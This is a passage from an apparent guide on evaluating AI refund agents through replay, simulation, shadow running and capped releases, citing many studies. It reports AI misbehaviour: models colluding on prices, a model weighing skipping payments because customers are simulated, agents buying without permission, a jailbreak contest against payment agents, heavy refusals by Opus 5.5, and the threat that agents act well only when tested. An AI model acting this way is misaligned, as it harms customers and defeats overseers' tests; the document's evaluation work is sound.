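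Kimi's drop is about 14% of the gamble's value, as large as Sonnet 5's change when the sum grew a millionfold. The retailer should therefore tell the agent in the trial that a real customer will get or lose the money, as the live system would. Realistic amounts are not enough if the agent believes it is playing with its own tokens.

### Whether Claude Opus 5 is stable

A stakes test is hard to interpret if the agent's choices also shift when nothing relevant has changed. Mikaelson and colleagues checked for such shifts in four leading models by repeating the same question, rewording it, and laying out the options differently. They describe Opus 5 as "substantially more stable" than GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, but their figures show the opposite. The measure is a standard deviation, so a higher number means less stability, and Opus 5 scores 0.312 tokens while none of the others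 exceeds 0.034.

The other checks also indicate that Opus 5 is the least stable of the four models. Showing the fixed amounts together instead of one at a time moved its certainty equivalent by 1.46 tokens but did not change the other three models' values. This is consistent with a later passage in the paper that calls those three almost perfectly stable.

Changing the layout affected Opus 5 more than switching from its own tokens to a person's, which made a difference of 1.10 tokens. A manager who tested small refunds in one format and large refunds in another could easily mistake an effect of the format for an effect of the stakes.

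### Newer models and new versions

Newer models are generally more consistent, which favours carrying criteria over from low-stakes to high-stakes work. Mikaelson and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families across 21 situations, some with tokens and some with realistic stories about medicine, farming or computing resources. They counted the situations that led a model to choose differently than it had on a plain gamble with similar numbers. There were 11 for Sonnet 4, 10 for GPT-4o, 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for DeepSeek V3. The successors to these four models each chose differently in at most one situation, a choice between investments for a teachers' pension fund.

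The older models could usually calculate a gamble's average value, but often chose based on the story instead. The newer ones mostly calculate the average and act on it. In the GPT family, among answers that chose the option with the higher average, the share that did not use the story at all rose from 35% to 93%.

This is mostly good news for a retailer. GPT-5.6 Sol's choices barely changed across plain gambles worth between 4 and 200 dollars or tokens on average, which is about the size of ordinary refunds, although they had changed by the time the stakes reached $10 million. But the newer GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models took little account of legal or ethical limits in the stories. If the retailer has a legal duty to refund certain customers, an agent that only compares averages may overlook that duty every time.

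Opus 5 is an exception to the trend. It was strongly risk-averse in six of the 13 realistic situations, and some of its reasons were good. In the pension fund case, it argued that a higher average return was not enough because teachers depend on fixed payments and could not recover from a bad decade. Llama 4 Maverick and GLM-5.2 were also more responsive to the numbers in plain gambles than their predecessors.

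Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of their main analysis, while Opus 5 refused none of its 17,750 questions. On one question about its own autonomy, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the fixed option came first. A retailer that upgraded from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would have to repeat its stakes test.

Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, provide some further evidence that versions differ. They measured how often models from six developers let a user's own wishes decide. They call this autonomy, but it is different from an agent's freedom to act without approval. In one scenario, a user with little savings wants to resign after a bad day and asks for a resignation letter. The model can write it or discuss the user's finances first.

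| Average share of answers that deferred to the user | Oldest models | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| Two low-stakes scenarios | 33% | 11% |
| Two high-stakes scenarios | 11% | 10% |

The older models deferred more often when less was at stake, while the newer ones deferred almost equally often at low and high stakes. In the same study, 1,649 Americans also chose to defer more often at low stakes (54% of the time) than at high stakes (46%). The models' average deferral rate at high stakes held steady even though individual models changed a lot. Gemini's rate fell from 35% to zero, while Grok's rose from zero to 41%.

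Each underlying share is based on only 27 to 42 usable answers. The low-stakes and high-stakes scenarios also deal with different subjects, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the stakes. Mitic and colleagues count the resignation as low-stakes, but it might be high-stakes for the user, who has little savings. The result is mainly useful as a warning that an average across suppliers can hide large changes in the one model the retailer uses.

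### Changes with no apparent justification

When an agent acts differently at higher stakes, it is often hard to tell whether the change is reasonable. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this problem by using a game in which standard theory predicts no change.

The game is the prisoner's dilemma. Two copies of the same model play suspects under interrogation, and each must cooperate with the other or betray it. If both cooperate, each gets a penalty of 2. If both betray, each gets 6. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets no penalty and the other gets 10. In a single round, betrayal is better for the individual whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Han and colleagues multiplied every penalty by the same number, using ten scales from 0.01 to 1,000. This changes the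 size of the penalties but not which choice is better.

Five models played on all ten scales, in five languages, with four pairings of "cooperative" and "selfish" personalities and ten repeats of each combination. That gave 10,000 games of ten rounds each.

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.371 | 0.452 | 0.081 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.399 | 0.494 | 0.095 |
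| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.682 | 0.872 | 0.190 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.438 | 0.680 | 0.243 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.274 | 0.910 | 0.636 |

Every model departed from the predicted zero by more than chance would explain. Grok mostly betrayed at the smallest penalties and mostly cooperated at ordinary ones. It went from the least cooperative of the five models at its lowest cooperation rate to the most cooperative at its highest, so the ranking did not carry over from one scale to another. In six of the ten pairs of models, cooperation rates tended to move in opposite directions. Averaging all five models gives a range of only 0.154, which is smaller than the range for three of them.

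The effect of instructions could also reverse as the stakes rose. When no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told to be cooperative, as expected. For Claude, the cooperative instruction lowered cooperation by 22 points at the small scales and raised it by 21 points at the large ones. If a manager adjusted an agent's instructions during a trial with tiny sums, those changes could therefore have the opposite effect on larger sums.

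These results are less alarming for refunds than they first appear, because most of the change occurred at or below the original penalties. Raising the original penalties 1,000-fold had no consistent effect across models. This pattern may arise because models handle fractions such as 0.06 differently from whole numbers. The retailer could check for this by writing the same small refund as $0.60 and as 60 cents.

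Three of the five models are also small versions of their developers' systems. Mikaelson and colleagues found that larger GPT models gave more stable answers than smaller ones, so a leading model might do better in this game, but nobody has shown that. The interrogation story stayed the same while the penalties grew, and a model that responds to the story as well as the numbers has some reason to change its behavior. No one gained or lost anything from the models' choices. Han and colleagues have shown, in one abstract game, that the scale of the penalties can affect a model's choices when it should not, and they do not claim a cause.

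Whether a choice costs the agent anything may matter more than the exact amount. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) compares a costless and a costly version of one sharing task and finds that the same agents look very different in the two. In GPT-4.1 mini, however, the effects stayed proportionally the same as the sum rose from 4 to 100 coins. A refund trial might therefore be misleading, even at realistic amounts, if the agent can give money away without using up any budget.

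### Permissive instructions

A promotion often changes the agent's instructions. The retailer tells a supervised agent to ask when it is unsure, but wants fewer interruptions after promoting it. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) tested how such a change affects shopping agents by giving 16 models simulated purchases based on real shoppers' review histories. In the favourable starting case, the product suited the shopper, the evidence answered the shopper's main concern, the price was normal and the shop accepted returns. The researchers then usually changed one of these facts at a time.

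They also used five versions of the instructions. The most cautious told the agent to buy only if certain and otherwise ask, and the most permissive told it to just buy the best match. The table shows how often the models held back from buying automatically.

| Problem with the purchase | Most cautious instructions | Most permissive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or conflicting evidence, fashion | 100% | 60% |
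| Missing or conflicting evidence, hotels | 98% | 59% |
| No returns, fashion | 92% | 17% |
| No refunds, hotels | 81% | 10% |

The models mostly disregarded reversibility, one of the four parts of the stakes, when their instructions were permissive. Their earlier restraint came largely from their instructions. The retailer would make a serious mistake if it measured the agent's caution under instructions to ask, then assumed that the caution would last once the agent had more autonomy. It should run the stakes test with the instructions the agent will have at that point.

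The models also differed more under permissive instructions than under cautious ones. With the most cautious version, every model held back on weak evidence almost every time, so a manager comparing them under supervision would have had no reason to prefer one to another. With the most permissive version, GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and several Gemini models still held back in nearly all cases, while GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-Next-80B almost always bought.

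The agents often had the information they needed to stop. In 60% of the purchases made on weak evidence, the model had itself reported that the evidence was missing or conflicting. A separate, cheaper model caught all the purchases on weak evidence when it checked them before they went through. However, the researchers had designed the evidence to be clearly sufficient or insufficient, and real product pages are messier.

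Price made little difference below the shopper's stated limit. Under neutral or permissive instructions, the models bought between 91% and 99% of the time whether an item cost 12% or 90% of the limit. At 120%, they almost never bought. The stated limit therefore restrained them much more than any general tendency to take more care with larger sums. The retailer should tell the agent its refund limit as well as enforce it in the payment system.

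Shimizu and colleagues also asked 15 people to play the shopper and say how far the agent should go. Even in the favourable case, 37 of 63 judgements were against an automatic purchase. Agreement between participants was low, so part of the problem is that owners want different things. The cases were short and synthetic, so the figures are better evidence of the direction in which behaviour changes than of how often a real shopping agent would overstep.

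### Whether a safe test can reproduce a dangerous opportunity

None of these experiments let a model do real damage. According to an argument associated with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, testers can never completely remove this limitation. A dangerous opportunity is one the agent could use to cause serious harm, and a safe test has to make that harm impossible, for example by connecting the agent to a fake bank account. An agent could therefore behave well whenever harm is impossible and badly when it is possible, and more safe tests would not reveal this. The first direct evidence would come from a real opportunity, when a failure might be too severe to learn from.

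*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates the premises of Carlsmith's 2022 argument about AI systems that seek power. One premise is that it will be harder to build capable systems that never seek power in unintended ways, whatever inputs they meet, than to build ones that sometimes do. Another is that some systems will meet inputs that lead them to seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion in damage. A system could pass every available test and still fail on an input that nobody could safely give it beforehand.

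One of the Rethink Priorities questions is close to this subject. It asked models to choose how many of every 100 decisions they could make without human review, either a guaranteed number or a gamble with even odds of 80 or 10. In the answers that Mikaelson and colleagues reproduce, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol turned down a guaranteed 34 because the gamble averaged 45. Opus 5 accepted a guaranteed 14, on the grounds that human oversight catches its errors. These answers don't show what a model would do with a real chance to escape review, because the models weren't given one.

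A good reply to the argument is that an agent can respond only to information it receives. If the retailer's software stops a payment after the agent has ordered it, the agent may have seen the same claim, tools and confirmation as in live operation, and so have no basis for acting differently. This method works well for a single refund but is harder to use for an opportunity that unfolds over weeks, because the test would need a fake bank with believable statements and fake customers who notice whether their money has arrived. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

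The retailer can also raise the stakes in stages, letting the agent pay real refunds of $50, then $500, then $5,000, and using each stage to forecast the next. This works only if the agent's behaviour changes gradually. The gambling results are encouraging because caution rose gradually as the sums grew, but in the shopping results purchases stopped abruptly once the price passed the stated limit. If an agent had an unknown threshold of its own at $20,000, its behaviour at $5,000 would not reveal it.

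The argument is also much weaker when no single failure would be ruinous. A retailer that can afford to lose $5,000 can find out how its agent handles $5,000 refunds by letting it handle some. The retailer cannot test access to the company's whole bank account this way, and good behaviour on refunds of any size would be poor evidence of how the agent would use that access. A refund agent does not need such access, so the retailer can simply never grant it.

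## Testing on the high-stakes task before the agent's actions take effect

The retailer can test its agent on refunds without letting it pay any. Staff can give it old claims and compare its decisions with the clerks' (replay), run it in an imitation shop with artificial customers and money (simulation), or have it decide today's claims while only the clerks' decisions take effect (shadow running). All three give the manager evidence about how the agent handles refunds rather than tickets, but each leaves something out.

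| Method | What it reproduces | What it leaves out | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Real claims, including rare and expensive ones | How customers would have answered this agent | The agent's decision differs from the record |
| Simulation | Conversations and actions that build on each other | Real customers, and anything the designers did not think of | Wrong final records, a broken rule or a poor balance |
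| Shadow running | Today's customers, policies and systems | Customers' reactions to the agent, and the payment itself | The agent's decision differs from the clerk's |

### Replaying past cases

Replay suits refunds because many errors in old cases have since been discovered. If the finance department discovered in March that a January claim was false, staff can give the agent the January file and see whether it would have paid the claim. They can also test it on every $5,000 claim from the past three years instead of waiting for new ones. Before using a file, they must remove anything added after the decision, such as a note about fraud, or the agent will have information that the clerk didn't.

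Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, replayed a multinational company's purchasing records, which cover 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million steps between purchase request and invoice payment. They built a simple agent from the oldest 80% of cases and tested it on the newest 50,347. The agent, which is not a language model, takes the step that most often followed the current situation in the older cases. The situation includes the last step, the type of item and the value.

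The agent passes a decision to a person if it has fewer than 50 older examples of the situation, if the typical value is too high, or if the next step is too uncertain. Pal and Bhattacharya measure this uncertainty in bits. The uncertainty is one bit when two next steps are equally likely, and two bits when four are. The table shows what happened as they let the agent act under more uncertainty.

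| Uncertainty allowed | Human checks per case | Agent's own steps that matched the record | Cases with no unchecked mismatch | Cases with no check and no mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 3.02 | 68.4% | 55.6% | 3.3% |
| 2 bits | 2.26 | 63.7% | 49.6% | 16.1% |
| 2.25 bits | 1.90 | 61.5% | 45.2% | 23.1% |

At two bits, the agent could act alone throughout 42.3% of cases, but only 16.1% of all cases finished with no escalation and no mismatch. So in 62% of the cases it handled entirely by itself, the agent departed from the record at least once.

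A mismatch is not always the agent's error, because staff can often do two steps in either order and they make mistakes too. These figures therefore measure how closely the agent imitated staff. There are fewer legitimate ways to handle a refund than a purchase with dozens of possible steps, so a mismatch on a refund is more likely to be a real disagreement. Someone would still have to review each mismatch and decide whether the agent or the staff member was right.

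A small change in the threshold can remove people from a large share of cases. Across the full set of records, raising the limit from 1.5 to 2 bits increased the share of decisions the agent could make alone from 53% to 72%, but the share of whole cases it could complete alone rose from 7% to 50%. The jump was larger for whole cases because a few routine situations, such as recording the arrival of goods or an invoice, occur in most of them. The retailer could see a similar jump if it stopped checking one common step, such as confirming that an item came back.

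The results also show that the same procedure can give different answers depending on how much an error costs. Suppose each human check costs $4, as it does for the retailer. Moving from 1.5 to 2.25 bits saves 1.12 checks, or $4.48, per case, but adds about ten cases in every 100 with a mismatch that nobody checked. The change saves money overall only if each such case costs less than about $43. A manager should therefore accept the looser setting if an error costs $5 and reject it if an error costs $5,000. This assumes that the human checkers never make mistakes.

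Even a record of 1.6 million steps contains little evidence about some decisions. When Pal and Bhattacharya described each situation in full detail, 12.5% of the steps were of a kind that appeared fewer than 1,000 times. The least predictable situations were mostly exceptions that people handled, such as changes to an approval. The agent's accuracy on new cases was also almost four points lower than predicted from older cases at each setting in the table.

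### Simulated shops and real shops

In a simulation, an agent's earlier decisions affect the situations it faces later. The best-known example in retail is Vending-Bench, from Andon Labs, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the agent's money at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. The best models earn only a small fraction of that.

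The final balance is a poor measure of how an agent handles refunds, because an agent that ignores a valid claim keeps the money and scores higher. The retailer would need to count a wrong refusal as a separate failure, as CFAgentBench does with forbidden payments in its mock banking software.

The balance also depends on which other agents are in the simulation. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a version in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines and could email one another. The models began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, but that figure could have been quite different with other rivals.

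Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real businesses, including the shop in Project Vend, which Anthropic presents as the natural next step after the simulation. The results from the others are patchy:

- **Office vending machines:** Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines, mostly at AI companies, with total sales of over $14,000. It is a sales figure, so it doesn't show whether the machines made a profit.
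- **A boutique in San Francisco:** An agent called Luna runs Andon Market. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human staff greet customers and fill the shelves. Luna had $100,000 and a three-year lease, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, and made mistakes with staff schedules and large unnecessary orders. An early account, *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*, puts its revenue at $2,000.
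- **A café in Stockholm:** ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that Gemini lost $6,000 running the café before GPT replaced it.

In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson attributed the gap mainly to people being able to talk to the real agent, whereas other AI models had played the customers in the simulation. The article also reports that agents can outperform humans in simulation. This does not necessarily contradict the $63,000 estimate, which is for a strong strategy in the newer version. Whether an agent "beats humans" depends a lot on which human performance it is compared with.

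If Petersson is right, an agent's simulated results overstate how well it will do in a real shop. It is much less clear whether the models that do better in simulation also do better in real shops. Testing that would require several models to run similar shops under similar conditions, but these businesses sold different things to different people. The café comes closest to such a test because two models ran it, although they did so one after the other. Even if Vending-Bench had ranked GPT above Gemini, a coin toss would have had a 50% chance of producing the same ranking. The retailer can reasonably use a simulation to reject an agent that fails with artificial customers, but should not rely on it to choose between two agents that pass.

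Models may also behave differently because they know the customers aren't real. A conference slide from Andon Labs, published by AI Engineer (2026), quotes Claude Fable 5 considering whether to skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". The model might cheat real customers too, or it might just be treating the exercise as a game. A model could also behave well because it thinks someone is testing it, and the test would then overstate how well it behaves in real work.

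Testing in a real shop removes the doubt about artificial customers, but nobody can run the same week there twice. Petersson (2026), in *Vending-Bench*, describes turning the histories of real shops into simulations that testers can rerun, which ZenML calls "digital clones". The retailer could copy Monday morning's refund queue, with its orders and emails, and give it to several agents. Once an agent replied to a customer, though, the customer's next response would have to be simulated.

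### CARE and whether the stages agree

Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a system much closer to the retailer's. Their agent handles customer service for Keeta, a food-delivery business owned by Meituan, and can issue refunds and compensation. Keeta had been using GPT-5.4 and wanted to replace it with a smaller model of its own, CARE-31B. It evaluated each version in three stages:

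1. **Simulated test.** The agent handles 559 cases based on the current service policy. The simulated customer knows only what a real customer would have seen, and a separate program keeps the order records. To pass, the agent must take the required steps, do nothing forbidden and leave the records in the right state. Telling the customer about a refund doesn't count if the agent never made it.
2. **Inspection of the traces.** Another AI model reads the simulated conversations and looks for bad decisions, including poor service and language errors that the first stage ignores. The share with a confirmed problem is the Bad Case rate.
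3. **Online comparison.** The new version and GPT-5.4 serve different customers over the same period, and Keeta compares how many ratings are four or five stars.

The combined score is the average of the simulated pass rate and the share of cases without a confirmed problem. A version can go on to the online comparison only if it scores at least as well as the version in use, and a person must approve its promotion. The third stage has real consequences because it involves real customers and refunds, but it also provides a check on the first two stages.

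| Version | Simulated cases passed | Bad Case rate | Combined score | Online satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 93.00% | 6.42% | 93.29 | −4.57 points |
| V1 | 93.12% | 4.35% | 94.39 | −8.02 points |
| V2 | 94.58% | 4.72% | 94.93 | −4.87 points |
| V3 | 95.30% | 4.47% | 95.42 | −3.13 points |
| V4 | 95.17% | 4.11% | 95.53 | +0.34 points |
| V5 | 94.10% | 1.97% | 96.07 | +1.73 points |
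| GPT-5.4 | 96.80% | 4.60% | 96.10 | |

The offline and customer results agree fairly well for the first and last versions. V0 was clearly behind GPT-5.4 in the offline tests and also did worse with customers. V5 almost matched GPT-5.4 offline, and its small lead in satisfaction could easily be due to chance. But from V0 to V1, the combined score rose by 1.1 points while the gap in satisfaction grew from 4.57 to 8.02 points. Jiang and colleagues had few ratings in the early periods, so the wider gap may be partly due to chance. Keeta still built V2 from V1.

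Another way to measure agreement is to check, for each pair of versions, whether the offline tests predict which one did better against GPT-5.4 online. The simulated pass rate does so in 9 of the 15 pairs, the Bad Case rate in 11 and the combined score in 13. Guessing would be right in 7 or 8. But assuming that the newer version was better would also be right in 13, so these results don't show that the offline tests added anything to that assumption.

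There is better evidence that the first two stages catch different problems. In one experiment, a different training method produced a model that handed customers to a human at the first opportunity. Its Bad Case rate was 1.88%, lower than V5's, because it made so few decisions. But it passed 15.1% of the simulated cases, so the simulated test found a problem that inspection had missed.

Satisfaction is also a weak final check for a retailer worried about paying too many refunds, since a customer who receives money they weren't owed will probably be happy. In the last period, CARE-31B was ahead of GPT-5.4 overall but 3.29 points behind on refunds and compensation, although each type of case had few ratings. The retailer would do better to audit a sample of the refunds that each version paid or refused. Jiang and colleagues have not yet measured how closely their simulated customers resemble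 real ones.

### Shadow running on live cases

In shadow running, the clerk decides each claim as usual and the agent's decision goes into a log. This is how the Vietnamese bank discovered that its agent had missed sanctions matches. The clerk should not see the agent's decision before making their own, because that would make the two more likely to agree. If they disagree on 3% of 10,000 monthly claims, a second clerk could review those 300 without knowing which decision was the agent's. At $4 per review, this would cost $1,200 a month. The second clerk should also review some claims where the first clerk and the agent agreed, in case both accepted a forged receipt.

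*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a shadow deployment in unusual detail, though the deployment tested a monitor rather than an agent that handles money. The monitor reads another AI system's output and looks for errors that the system has turned into convincing text, such as an analysis of a "platform crisis" it had invented from an error page. During the shadow deployment, the monitor recorded its alarms but did not alert anyone.

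Wu wrote down the conditions for going live before reading the shadow data. Any recurring false alarm had to be fixed, the monitor had to have either caught a real error or raised no alarms, and days without alarms had to cost almost nothing. In the first production run, the day before the official 26-day window began, the monitor wrongly flagged repeated star ratings as filler text. About ten sources used the same format, so the false alarm would have recurred every day. Wu fixed the problem that day, and the monitor raised no alarms during the next 26 days.

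The monitor raised no alarms during the 12 live days in the study's records. Wu had promised in advance not to present a lack of alarms as success, and so reports the accuracy of its live alarms as undefined. In earlier offline tests, the monitor had caught all six examples of known errors but none of the four examples of new ones. About three weeks after it went live, a person reading a routine report noticed two false credibility labels that the monitor's rules could not detect. A long period without alarms may therefore mean only that the monitor can't detect the errors that are occurring.

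The retailer should set its own conditions in advance too, but make them harder to pass by doing nothing. For example, it could require the agent to refuse 90% of the false claims that staff plant among the real ones. Otherwise, an agent that pays every claim might look good in a month when almost every customer is honest.

Shadow running also cannot test the switch to live operation. Just before the monitor went live, Wu found that the setting to turn it on never reached the program, so the monitor would have stayed in shadow mode. On the first live day, another fault kept its alarms from affecting the quality scores, even though they were marked as counted in the reports. Both faults made the monitor do too little, but a similar fault in the refund system could pay a customer twice. Months of shadow running would not reveal it because the agent does not use the payment connection in shadow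 mode. The manager's tests on a copy of the payment system should therefore cover that connection too.

### How long shadow running must last

Some important claims are rare. Suppose that 0.1% of refunds involve an order paid for partly with a gift card, and the agent might return the whole amount to the customer's bank card. The chance of seeing at least one of these in n claims is:

1 − 0.999^n

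The chance of seeing at least one gift-card claim reaches 95% after about 3,000 claims, which takes nine days at the retailer's 10,000 claims a month. A small shop with 500 claims a month would need six months. But the manager needs many more than one gift-card claim to estimate the agent's error rate on them.

| What the manager wants | Gift-card claims needed | Total claims in shadow running | Time at 10,000 claims a month |
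|---|---|---|---|
| A 95% chance of seeing at least one | 1 | About 3,000 | 9 days |
| A 95% chance of seeing at least ten | 10 | About 15,700 | 7 weeks |
| 95% confidence that the agent gets no more than 5% of them wrong | 59 with no errors | About 59,000 on average | 6 months |
| 95% confidence that it gets no more than one in 500 wrong | About 1,500 with no errors | About 1.5 million on average | 12.5 years |

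These figures assume that gift-card claims arrive at random throughout the year. If most come in January, nine days in June may well contain none. The manager also has to think to treat gift cards as a separate type, because the agent's errors on them will barely affect its overall error rate.

Replay is much faster for a rare type of claim that the manager already knows about. Three years of records at the same volume would contain about 360 gift-card claims, which the agent could process in an afternoon. Shadow running is more useful for recent changes and for types of claim that nobody has thought to look for.

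### When the agent's decision changes what happens next

In replay and shadow running, the agent's decision never affects what happens next. Suppose a clerk refuses a late return, and the customer replies with proof that the parcel was delayed. If the agent had given the refund at once, it would never have needed the proof. If it had refused more rudely, the customer might have gone to a consumer court instead of replying. The rest of the recorded conversation follows from the clerk's decision, and any later evidence is about whether that decision was right.

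The same problem affects Pal and Bhattacharya's results. At two bits, about half of the test cases contained at least one mismatch that nobody checked. After each mismatch, the test returned the agent to the situation that staff had created. A live agent would have continued from its own decision, which might have led to more errors or given it a chance to notice the first one.

In a simulation, the agent's decisions can change what happens next, but only in ways the designers have modelled. Simulated customers won't tell their friends about a generous agent unless someone programs them to. The designers would then have to guess how quickly word spreads and how many people take advantage of the agent, which are some of the main things the retailer wants to find out.

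How much this matters depends on the type of claim. Replay leaves out little that affects the decision if a customer submits a form and all the documents together and a clerk normally decides without asking anything else, but much more if customers can argue, send new evidence or try again tomorrow. The manager can check how many past claims needed no further messages and give more weight to replay for those. To find out how customers respond to the agent on the other claims, the retailer will eventually have to let some of the agent's decisions take effect in a live trial with a cap on the possible loss.

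## Releasing real authority in capped steps and withdrawing it

In a capped release, the agent acts for real within a fixed limit on amount, number of cases or permissions. The retailer's agent would pay real customers from a budget the company can afford to lose. The manager could then see how customers respond to the agent and whether the payment connection works, which replay, simulation and shadow running cannot show.

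### Setting the first cap

The manager should set the first cap on the safer assumption that every refund will be wrong, not on an estimate of the agent's failure rate, because the manager's estimates all come from tickets or from tests in which no money moved. If the agent may pay 100 refunds of at most $50 each, the retailer can lose at most $5,000. A retailer that can bear that loss can start without assuming that any part of the ticket record carries over. One that can bear only $1,000 should start with 20 refunds.

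The limit has to apply to the total for the whole stage, because a limit of 100 refunds a day would still let the agent pay out $150,000 in a month.

The $5,000 doesn't cover the harm from wrong refusals, so at this stage the agent should be able to pay a claim or pass it to a clerk, but not refuse it. If its messages to customers come from fixed templates, it is less likely to invent a policy, as Air Canada's chatbot did.

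An error-free first stage is fairly weak evidence that the agent is reliable. It puts the zero-failure bound at about 3%, and an agent that gets one refund in 50 wrong still has a 13% chance of completing all 100 without an error. The stage is mainly useful for finding frequent errors and faults in the payment connection, such as a refund that goes out twice. A clerk can check all 100 refunds the next day for $400.

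### Raising one limit at a time

After a clean stage, the manager can raise the number of refunds, raise the maximum amount or expand the agent's permissions. If the manager makes two of these changes at once and errors appear, it will be hard to tell which change caused them. The table shows one possible sequence.

| Stage | What rises | Maximum refund | Number of refunds | Most the agent can lose |
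|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First release, to the original card only | $50 | 100 | $5,000 |
| 2 | Number | $50 | 500 | $25,000 |
| 3 | Amount | $250 | 100 | $25,000 |
| 4 | Permission to refund to a different card | $50 | 100 | $5,000 |

Stage 3 reduces the number of refunds so that the total at risk stays the same. This doesn't make the result harder to interpret, because paying fewer refunds adds no new kind of risk. Only refunds above $50 should count towards the 100, or the agent might spend most of the stage on small claims it has already shown it can handle.

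Stage 4 returns to the first cap because a new permission creates new ways to fail. An agent that can pay only the original card cannot send money to a stranger, however badly it judges a claim, so its clean record before Stage 4 contains no evidence about how it chooses a recipient.

Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* that an agent maintaining online services should gain authority only when an evaluation at the new level of authority shows good results and acceptable side effects. The agent needs the new authority before anyone can evaluate how it uses it, so a capped release first grants it for a small number of cases.

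There are few examples to copy. Of the 22 systems in one survey, 14 only advise people, six can investigate but not change anything, and two can make changes. Neither of those two has been compared with an alternative in live operation.

### Enforcing the limits outside the agent

The payment system should enforce the limits, because an agent can lose an instruction during a long session or be talked out of it, as Claudius was. A check in the payment system depends only on the proposed payment, so it applies regardless of what a customer has persuaded the agent to believe.

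Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, measured how much such a check adds. Uchibeke took 4,371 attempts from a public contest that offered up to $6,500 in prizes for making a payment agent break its policy, and replayed them against 14 models in a simulated bank. In one design, the bank made any transfer the model requested. In the other, a fixed program compared each request with a written policy before the transfer went through. The model, prompt and settings were the same in both.

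The main comparison covers three policies that allowed some recipients and forbade others. An evaluation is one replay of an attempt against one model.

| | Model alone | Model behind the check |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Evaluations with a payment request | 28,543 | 25,527 |
| Evaluations with a completed payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Transfers to a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

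The check reached zero while still letting thousands of payments through. The models had not become more careful, since they still made 148 requests to pay a forbidden recipient, all of which the check denied. The zero is therefore evidence about the models and the check working together, and a clean record behind the check would not justify giving one of these models direct access to the bank.

A manager can easily make the same mistake with a capped release. Suppose the agent completes 500 refunds under a $50 limit with no loss above $50, but the payment system blocks two attempts to pay $5,000. Raising the limit to $5,000 would let the next such attempt through. The manager should count each blocked attempt as a failure by the agent, even though the retailer lost nothing on it.

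None of the 69,297 evaluations resulted in a transfer, but they came from only 790 contest sessions, and Uchibeke replayed each attempt against many models. Uchibeke therefore uses the more cautious upper bound of 0.38% on the transfer rate, which counts each session as one piece of evidence. Treating the evaluations as independent would lower the bound to 0.0043%.

The failures without the check were also concentrated. One participant's session produced 67 of the 140 forbidden transfers (47.9%), and only 24 sessions produced any. Similarly, one customer who finds a weakness in a refund agent could keep using it. The retailer should therefore limit refunds per customer as well as in total, and count how many customers received a wrong refund.

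Five of the 14 models made no forbidden transfers even without the check. Uchibeke argues against a retailer choosing one of these models and skipping the check, partly because the models' order changed with the policy. Under a separate policy that allowed any recipient, the models' rates ranged from 0% to 42.4%, but this order did not predict which models would later pay a forbidden recipient. This is evidence against the idea that model rankings carry over between two versions of the same payment task.

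Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check, and designed, ran and analysed the test alone. The result is still fairly credible because it comes from counting recorded transfers, and most of the data is public. It is less clear how the check would perform in a shop, because the test included no ordinary customers and so does not show how often the check would block a legitimate payment.

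The check also can't tell whether anyone is owed the money. It would approve a $40 refund to the right card for an item the customer never sent back. For the retailer, a useful check would enforce these rules:

- The money goes only to the card that paid for the order.
- The refund is no more than the stage's limit or the price paid, whichever is lower.
- Each item can be refunded once.
- The system reserves the money from the remaining budget before it pays, so that two simultaneous refunds cannot both spend the last $50.

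The agent's account must not be able to change any of these rules. The rules limit how large a wrong refund can be and where it can go, but the manager still has to measure how often the agent approves one.

### Four states for a change to the agent

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, applies a similar approach to changes in an agent's instructions, memory, tools or model. The proposal is mainly for agents that suggest their own changes, but it would work equally well for changes made by staff. Each change moves through four states:

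1. Candidate: the team freezes the proposed version, so that nobody can adjust it during the test.
2. Audit-passed: the version has improved on at least one chosen measure, has not become much worse on any protected measure, and has passed mandatory checks such as permission limits. The test cases must be new.
3. Canary: the version handles a limited amount of live work, with limited permissions.
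4. Committed: the version becomes the regular one after meeting conditions that the team set before the canary began.

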